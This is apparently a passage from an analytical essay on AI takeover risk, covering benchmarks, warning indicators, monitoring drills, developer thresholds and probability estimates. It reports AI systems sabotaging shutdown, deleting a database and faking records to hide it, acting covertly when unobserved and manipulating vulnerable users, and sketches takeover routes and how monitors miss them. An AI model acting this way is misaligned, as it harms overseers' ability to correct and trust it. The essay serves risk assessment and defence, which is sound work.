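A model that fails a test of one ability may still be dangerous, because users, hired workers or other AI systems can supply the ability it lacks. Shevlane and colleagues gave crowdworkers as an example three years before RentAHuman opened.

They deliberately left out risks that depend mainly on social, political and economic forces, since testing a model reveals little about them. This excludes most of gradual disempowerment and much of the third stage. For example, whether a country can run its ports without a particular AI system depends on the country as much as on the AI.

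TakeOverBench, a website that the campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched in January 2026, connects these abilities to four takeover scenarios. In these, AI uses weapons of mass destruction, uses persuasion and manipulation, improves itself, or colludes with other AIs in powerful positions. The persuasion scenario is closest to the three-stage model and needs six abilities, including planning, hacking and self-proliferation. The self-improvement scenario needs only one, AI development. Nobody has established how high an AI would have to score for any of these scenarios to be possible.

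The tests on TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page are often weak measures of the abilities they represent. The page uses ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, to represent political strategy. Shevlane and colleagues suggested forecasting as one sign of this ability, but a good forecaster may be unable to hold a coalition together. For persuasion, the page uses MakeMeSay, a game in which a model tries to get another player to say a codeword. Deception, one of the original nine abilities, has no test on the page.

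Scores also go out of date quickly. Around March 2026, the best results listed for persuasion and self-proliferation both came from models about 13 months old. The self-proliferation score was 68%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Success rates rose steeply in Palisade's replication tests, and all the Claude models in those tests were released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Even a current score can mislead, because it depends on what someone chose to count as 100%. TakeOverBench scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 12% for long-horizon planning, which means its METR time horizon was 12% of 40 hours, or just under five hours. The site originally set 100% at eight hours, and on that scale the same result would have been 60%.

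### Which signs to look for

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, focuses on monitoring behaviour rather than abilities. It uses a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. In the report, an indicator is a behaviour to look out for, and an indication is evidence that it has happened.

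They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing a wrong goal that training never distinguished from the intended one. Drift is a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use.

Unlike an ability score, an indication provides some evidence about an AI's inclinations. For instance, the report describes a Palisade experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the easiest of the seven indications to monitor, because it leaves traces such as unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission.

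Other indicators are too broad to be much use as warnings of takeover. For example, the report counts insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, but a software company would see that every day. The report itself cites a study that found security flaws in about 12% of AI-generated files.

The report also proposes six warning levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several systems or uses. The criteria for Level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

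Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and their examples suggest why it would be hard to determine. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely said that the deletion could not be reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. It also involved concealment and harm, so it arguably meets most of the description of Level 4. Yet they call it isolated and quickly contained, and Stix and colleagues used a coding agent's deletion of a database to illustrate their mildest degree of lost control. The Hugging Face breach is just as hard to classify, because it began in a controlled test and ended on another company's servers.

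Some early signs will be visible only to people inside an AI company. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose newest system speeds up AI research tenfold. Some employees are worried but don't know whom to tell. The paper recommends regular government interviews with staff, a hotline, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. It also recommends that governments agree in advance which events would trigger an emergency plan.

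An OpenAI team noticed its agents' message board in late May 2026, about six weeks before the main attack. A resident inspector might have asked about it, but could also have accepted the same reassurances as everyone else.

### Where to intervene

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each risk from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. In the example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI (the hazard) makes biological weapons and drones (the event), leading to human extinction (the consequence). For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, which displaces human workers until people lose their autonomy.

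These two paths call for intervention at different points. On the sudden path, people have to act early, for instance by halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. On the gradual path, early action is difficult because most people want generally capable AI. Society would have to manage how it enters the economy and make sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

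Neither path includes a period in which an AI bribes, persuades or blackmails people, so both leave out the middle stage of the three-stage model, where many of the opportunities to stop the freight system arose. A bank could have questioned the firm in Tallinn, and the port official could have gone to the police. Chin acknowledges that each path is only one scenario for its risk and that the analysis assigns no probabilities.

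Sienicki and Sienicki start with the barriers that should prevent a catastrophe. For a misaligned AI, these are alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and society's ability to recover. The barriers don't have to fail in this order, and some routes avoid one or more of them. For example, a person who uses an obedient AI to do harm bypasses the alignment barrier. The objection that attackers skip steps therefore applies less to barrier analysis than to the kill chain.

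Adding barriers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss only 0.1%. But if all three use the same AI model and share its blind spots, they could together miss as many as 10%.

Sienicki and Sienicki also suggest quantities that researchers could measure without waiting for a catastrophe: the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while a response could still work, the chance that they stop it once they have detected it, and the chance that society recovers from a given disruption.

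A company could estimate the first two with drills. On randomly chosen days, it could have an agent rent a server without permission and record whether staff noticed and what they did. Suppose staff noticed in time in eight drills out of ten and shut the server down in six of those eight. The company would have failed in four drills, and in two of those staff had noticed in time but didn't shut the server down. OpenAI failed in the same way in June, when staff let the test continue after an alarm.

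### A watch list for the three stages

The table below applies these methods to the three-stage sketch. It divides the first two stages because researchers measure their parts in different ways.

| Stage | Ability to test | Indicator | Possible intervention | Present quality of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Completing long tasks; recognising tests | Reasoning about how to avoid oversight | Shorter tasks; narrower permissions | Fair, but the best models have outgrown the main test |
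| Gaining resources | Hacking; self-replication; earning money | Unexplained servers, accounts or copies of weights | Spending limits; identity checks; changing passwords | Good for laboratory tasks, poor for income in a real market |
| Influence through opinion | Persuasion, including over long periods | Networks of false accounts; a chatbot that keeps returning to one cause | Outside audits of popular chatbots | Good for single chats, poor for long relationships and for leaders |
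| Influence through payment, threats and hacking | Blackmail; recruiting helpers; taking over systems | Forged approvals; officials who suddenly change position | A second person's approval; safe ways to report blackmail | Fair for hacking, poor for blackmail, almost none for bribery |
| Disempowerment | Keeping control against organised opposition | Essential services that nobody can run without the AI; shutdown orders that fail | Manual backups; regular shutdown drills | Very poor, with no standard test |

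The last row, where mistakes would do the most harm, has the weakest measurements, partly because it would be extremely dangerous to test whether an AI could hold on to power against a real government. Testing a country's dependence on AI is much safer. If the government in the freight example had made its ports run without the scheduling software for one day every year, it would probably have learned how dependent they were before it ordered a shutdown. The drills would have annoyed shippers and cost money, and after several uneventful years a minister would have been tempted to cancel them.

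### Quiet or ordinary-looking steps

A watch list helps only if the signs on it are visible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that models act covertly less often when they know they are being evaluated. A test that finds no covert behavior can therefore mislead, as in the blackmail tests.

They also describe research in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users and behave properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, an auditor who checked conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable user. Checking more users would help, but the auditor would still have to recognise manipulation in a few conversations among many harmless ones.

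The first-stage signs are also common in ordinary business. Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, and ten of them are copies of a rogue AI. Its monitoring system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate customers. The provider has about 10,000 alarms to investigate, and only about one in 1,100 is real. Investigators who found nothing in the first few hundred might reasonably start ignoring the rest.

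Drawing on the "deceive" column of the kill chain grid, a company could plant fake administrator passwords that no legitimate task requires. This should produce fewer false alarms, because any attempt to use one would be hard to explain innocently. A careful AI might recognise the trap, but in July 2026 an OpenAI model used signing keys that earlier agents had left behind, and a planted key might well have caught it.

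The second stage has no obvious warning sign. A rogue AI that hires lobbyists through a legal company looks like any other client, and its money may come from real customers. Investigators could check who owns the company, but many human clients also hide behind shell companies.

Some paths to disaster may be missing from the table. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn of routes nobody has thought of and of AI systems that act faster than people can respond. They also note that the systems involved might already be widely used by Level 4.

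### What developers and the EU do about loss of control

Several AI companies promise stronger safeguards when their models reach set levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Their thresholds for loss of control often concern AI research, a stage in Bostrom's account that the three-stage sketch leaves out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement because it could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". A model reaches the highest threshold, Critical, if it works as a superhuman research scientist or produces a generation's improvement in AI models unusually quickly.

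*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement" in measurable terms. It also says that self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safety report that had no outside evaluators. It proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and having an independent body do the evaluation. Outside evaluation would be an improvement, but two months is more than 300 working hours, and METR's test already struggles to measure time horizons of 16 hours.

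Anthropic also uses a threshold for AI research, but requires a written argument when a model crosses it. The argument must identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them. It is more like a barrier analysis than a benchmark score, and its value depends on how critically people read it.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes a procedure for external review of these reports.

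The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Chin lists the others as cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Code describes risk modelling as a structured way to specify the pathways by which a model's risks might materialise. The three-stage sketch could serve as a first draft of one such pathway, though it would need far more detail about the particular model and its safeguards.

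OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four categories. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, and the review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticised that decision. The newer document gives harmful manipulation its own tier, so OpenAI again has a formal category for part of the second stage.

In 2026, hacking tested OpenAI's thresholds before self-improvement did. After the Hugging Face breach, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that AI safety experts thought the models involved might have crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It later announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities. This is a cautious standard because it doesn't require proof that a model has them.

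eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, was tightening its agents' network access and permissions, and was preparing a new version of the framework. This was almost six weeks after the main attack on Hugging Face began.

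## Estimating the probability of the whole sequence

A government deciding how much to spend on safety needs some idea of how likely the whole sequence is. Researchers often call this kind of estimate P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it, and people who quote a figure may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

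### Multiplying the stages

The usual approach is to split the outcome into steps and multiply their probabilities. For the three-stage model, the rule is

P(all three stages) = P(resources) × P(influence | resources) × P(disempowerment | resources and influence)

where the vertical bar means "given". If the three probabilities were 20%, 10% and 5%, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

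Multiplying the probabilities of the three stages gives the exact probability of the whole sequence, as long as each later probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. The last one, for example, is the chance of an AI taking lasting control once it already has servers and money and has intimidated a few officials.

Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, giving a probability for each of the report's six premises about the period up to 2070. Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith published their final estimates, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

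| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Some seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
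| This grows into the disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

"High-impact" means the systems together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith gave the next step only 40% because damage on that scale is still very far from the loss of all human power, and people might organize an effective response in between.

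Carlsmith asked readers to treat the 5% as very tentative. Low and high guesses for every premise gave a range of about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall figure to more than 10%, but did not update the figures for the individual premises. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now that companies sell AI agents and compete to improve them. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 9.9%.

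The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. The two sides disagreed most about high-impact power-seeking and its growth into disempowerment, the two claims that the three-stage model describes. Carlsmith's probabilities for those two multiply to 26%, and the superforecasters' to 1.25%. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their estimates, because he found their written arguments not very persuasive and their record on long-range questions is less proven. Carlsmith gave the last premise 95% and the superforecasters gave it 40%, a difference that seemed to him largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant.

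### When the stages share a cause

Multiplying goes wrong when people use each stage's overall probability instead of its probability given the earlier stages. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rogue AI is strong, in which case it passes each of the three stages with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is weak, and passes each with probability 0.1. The overall probability of passing any one stage is

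0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

The cube of 0.34 is about 0.04, which suggests a 4% chance of takeover. But the AI is either strong at every stage or weak at every stage, so the true figure is

0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.22

or 22%, more than five times as high.

If an AI passes the first stage, the probability that it is a strong one rises from 30% to 79%, which gives it a 74% chance of passing the second stage. If it passes that too, its chance of passing the third is 88%. Multiplying these two chances by the 34% chance of passing the first stage gives the correct probability of passing all three, about 22%.

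News that the first stage has happened should therefore change the estimate for the later stages. In this example, it raises the chance of takeover from 22% to 65%. The Hugging Face breach should change an actual estimate by less, because the agents had many of the skills the first stage requires but seem to have been acting only to get a high test score.

In cybersecurity, researchers can sometimes compare a multiplied estimate with a test of the whole sequence. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that an AI-assisted attack would succeed. Multiplying their estimates for the separate phases gave 8.4%, while evidence from end-to-end tests, in which AI agents attempt a complete attack on a practice network, gave 60%. They call the gap an open modelling question, and a shared cause is only one possible explanation. Their inputs are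 illustrative, and the practice network gives every AI the same way in, which may make the attack easier. Still, the two methods differ by a factor of seven in a field with plenty of incidents and repeatable tests, whereas nobody can run an end-to-end test of a takeover.

Success at one stage can also make the next one harder. An AI that stole as much as the Bybit hackers did would have plenty of money for bribes, but investigators from several countries would also be looking for it. In that case, multiplying the overall probabilities would give too high an estimate.

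### Vivid stories and long lists of steps

Adding details to a story makes it less likely to be true, even when they make it easier to believe. Many people would find the freight scenario more plausible than the bare claim that an AI will force a government to withdraw a shutdown order, because the scenario explains how it could happen. But the scenario can't be more likely than the claim, because the claim is true whenever the scenario is. Thinking otherwise is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If a story depends on six details, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the story has a 26% chance of being true.

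Splitting the story into steps makes these details visible, but it can push the estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this problem the "multiple stage fallacy", a term Carlsmith's report cites. When forecasters judge a later step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier ones have happened, and they are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 99% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 90% chance, but a forecaster who gives each step 90% will estimate about 35%.

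Something like this may have happened to the superforecasters. Multiplying their median answers gives 0.2%, but when they estimated the probability that all six premises were true, they said 1%. Part of the difference may arise because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products. Even so, a fivefold gap between two estimates from the same people is a good reason not to treat either as precise.

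Carlsmith tried to check for the bias by cutting the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. Rewriting the premises as reasons to expect a good outcome gave a matching 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. These results are weak reassurance, because Carlsmith already knew the original answer and was trying to be consistent. Using fewer premises can also hide necessary steps.

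*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a deeper objection. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for catastrophe to occur, but one could instead ask what people would have to do to make catastrophe extremely unlikely, and the choice can change the answer a lot. If an AI needs four things to go right, each with an 80% chance, it takes over in about 41% of cases. If people need four things to go right to prevent a takeover, with the same odds, the AI takes over in about 59% of cases. According to the review, the researcher Nate Soares had a similar concern and thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as a set of alternative failures, any one of which would be enough for catastrophe.

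Both descriptions can be true at once. A particular rogue AI has to get past the cloud provider, the bank and the port official, so one alert person might stop it. But people have to stop every rogue AI that tries, for as long as such systems exist.

### Other routes and repeated attempts

Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. It excludes cases in which someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or releases one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, and the alternative scenarios described earlier would add more. How much more depends on how much the scenarios overlap. Three routes with a 5% chance each give a total of about 14% if they are independent, but only 5% if they occur in the same possible futures.

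Sienicki and Sienicki warn against drawing conclusions about overall risk from one blocked path, and they decline to estimate that risk numerically.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If attempts are independent, a defence that stops 98% of rogue AIs has about an 87% chance of failing at least once against a hundred of them.

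But copies of one AI share its weaknesses, so whatever stops one copy may stop the others, and the total probability could stay close to 2%.

A failed attempt may also alert defenders. Suppose that each failure leads to repairs that cut the next attempt's chance of success by 5%, from 2% to 1.9%, then to about 1.8%, and so on. A hundred attempts then have about a 33% chance of producing at least one success, and further attempts add almost nothing.

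Carlsmith expects failures to provoke this kind of response, including product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. One precedent is nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back partly because of a few well-known accidents. The response might come too late if AI improved very quickly. An AI could also behave well until it had a good chance of taking power, which would leave people few failures to learn from. OpenAI did tighten its agents' permissions after the July 2026 breach, which suggests that at least one company learns from an obvious failure.

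### Fault trees and survival stories

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants draw fault trees to keep track of the different ways an accident could happen. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes. An AND gate in the tree joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for catastrophe: superintelligence is possible by this route, somebody builds the AI that starts the process, containment fails, people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from doing harm. The tree also includes points where people could intervene, such as review boards for risky research.

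Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because many of the values are highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would take a lot more research. They assume, for the purposes of the analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself, so their tree continues past the end of the three-stage model to what the AI does with its power.

A small fault tree for the three-stage model shows how much the OR gates matter. In this example, a rogue AI can get resources by earning money, stealing money or hijacking servers, and influence by persuasion, bribery, blackmail or hacking. Using invented numbers, each method has an independent 10% chance of working well enough, and an AI that has both resources and influence has a 5% chance of gaining lasting control.

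- Resources: 1 − 0.9³ = 27%
- Influence: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%
- Whole sequence: 0.27 × 0.34 × 0.05 = about 0.5%

An assessor who considered only theft and blackmail would get 0.05%, roughly a ninth of the full figure.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) instead list four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aimed to. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier ones failing.

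Someone who gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance arrives at a 6.25% risk. With a 10% chance each, the risk is about 66%, and with a 90% chance each, it is 0.01%. A ninefold difference in the chance given to each story therefore changes the estimated risk by a factor of 6,561.

Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to justify a probability below 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to disempower humanity must be 75% sure that safe goals or oversight will work if it does, to bring the risk down to 5%. They are especially doubtful about oversight because small risks add up over the thousands of years they consider. An annual failure rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of failure over a thousand years, although that assumes people never improve their safeguards.

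The four layers also affect one another. In one example, a safety system in 2030 stops an AI from destroying a small city. This success of oversight makes a ban on more powerful AI less likely, because no disaster has occurred. Nobody passes a ban, and ten years later a system that can get past the same safeguards destroys humanity.

In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that this method overestimates the risk if it leaves out ways to survive. For instance, many misaligned AI systems might prevent one another from taking over. Estimates like Carlsmith's tend to be too low because they leave out ways humanity could be destroyed. Dung suggests treating the first kind of estimate as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

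This check is useful, but the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities behind them. Carlsmith's figures and the superforecasters' give "lower bounds" of 5% and 0.2% for the same argument. Carlsmith's 5% also can't be paired directly with a figure from Cappelen and colleagues. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, and Cappelen and colleagues don't count AI's political control over humanity as destruction if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

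### Asking experts directly

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing steps, but their answers depend heavily on the question and on who is asked. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts, including academics, policymakers, corporate risk specialists and staff at AI safety institutes. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if organisations took no further measures against them. With practical, affordable measures, they still put the chance above 10% for five of the risks.

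The survey's definition of a catastrophe is much broader than human disempowerment. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The $100 billion threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. The 24 risks also include inequality and environmental harm. An expert could expect several of these catastrophes by 2030 and still think a takeover was very unlikely.

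A smaller survey asked about an outcome closer to the third stage. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. The question was not limited to AI, and at least one respondent had nuclear war in mind. Respondents also disagreed about whether humanity would count as disempowered if AI systems ran the world according to human values.

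| Who | What they estimated | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | The same, with all six premises true | By 2070 | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI, if human-level general AI arrives by 2070 | By 2200 | 6% |
| 272 experts in the MIT survey | A catastrophic outcome from each of 24 AI risks | 2025 to 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of them |
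| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25% |

Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have already decided that the danger deserves their attention. Carlsmith acknowledged a similar bias in 2021, having discussed these issues mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites work by Field showing that experts disagree partly because some know the main AI safety arguments better than others. Field also found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A survey's average may therefore depend mostly on how many people from each camp took part.

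But experts who know the arguments aren't necessarily right about them. Those who have studied AI safety may worry more because they understand the danger better, or because the field attracts people who were already inclined to worry. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the numbers are good for

Some critics think that estimating this probability makes speculation look more precise than it is. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and describes a fragmented literature with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, but none of the three stages requires an AI to have either.

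The review is a limited guide to the current debate. Bareis and colleagues searched the databases in September 2024, before most of the experiments on replication and blackmail and well before the Hugging Face breach. They also left out blogs and other work that was not peer reviewed, where much of the discussion takes place. Even if a claim that a risk is high lacks support, that is not evidence that the risk is low.

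Their more damaging complaint is that few papers considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or how people would respond. The last stage depends on these things, so a probability of disempowerment that leaves them out is close to a guess. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the probability into four parts and calls its own values "rough numerical guesses".

Such guesses are most useful for finding out where people disagree. Carlsmith put the overall risk at 5%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. Their answers about each step show that they should discuss what happens after a misaligned system is deployed, especially whether $1 trillion of damage would make people regain control or show that they had already lost it.

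Multiplying the stage probabilities also lets a planner compare some safety measures without a reliable estimate of the total risk. If regular shutdown drills halved the chance that an AI with influence could take lasting control, they would halve the risk from that path, whether it started at 0.2% or 20%. The planner could compare this reduction with the effect of better identity checks at cloud companies. For a fair comparison, the planner would also need to consider whether each measure just diverted the AI to another route.

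The totals are much less useful. A forecaster's move from 5% to 7% is no reason to prefer one policy to another. Even the superforecasters' 0.2% is more than 600 times the risk Compton was willing to accept before the first atomic test, so any figure in the table is high enough to justify modest precautions such as spending limits on AI agents. The case for halting the development of more powerful AI depends much more on the number. A government might reasonably refuse at 0.2% and agree at 25%, and it has no reliable way to tell which is closer to the truth.
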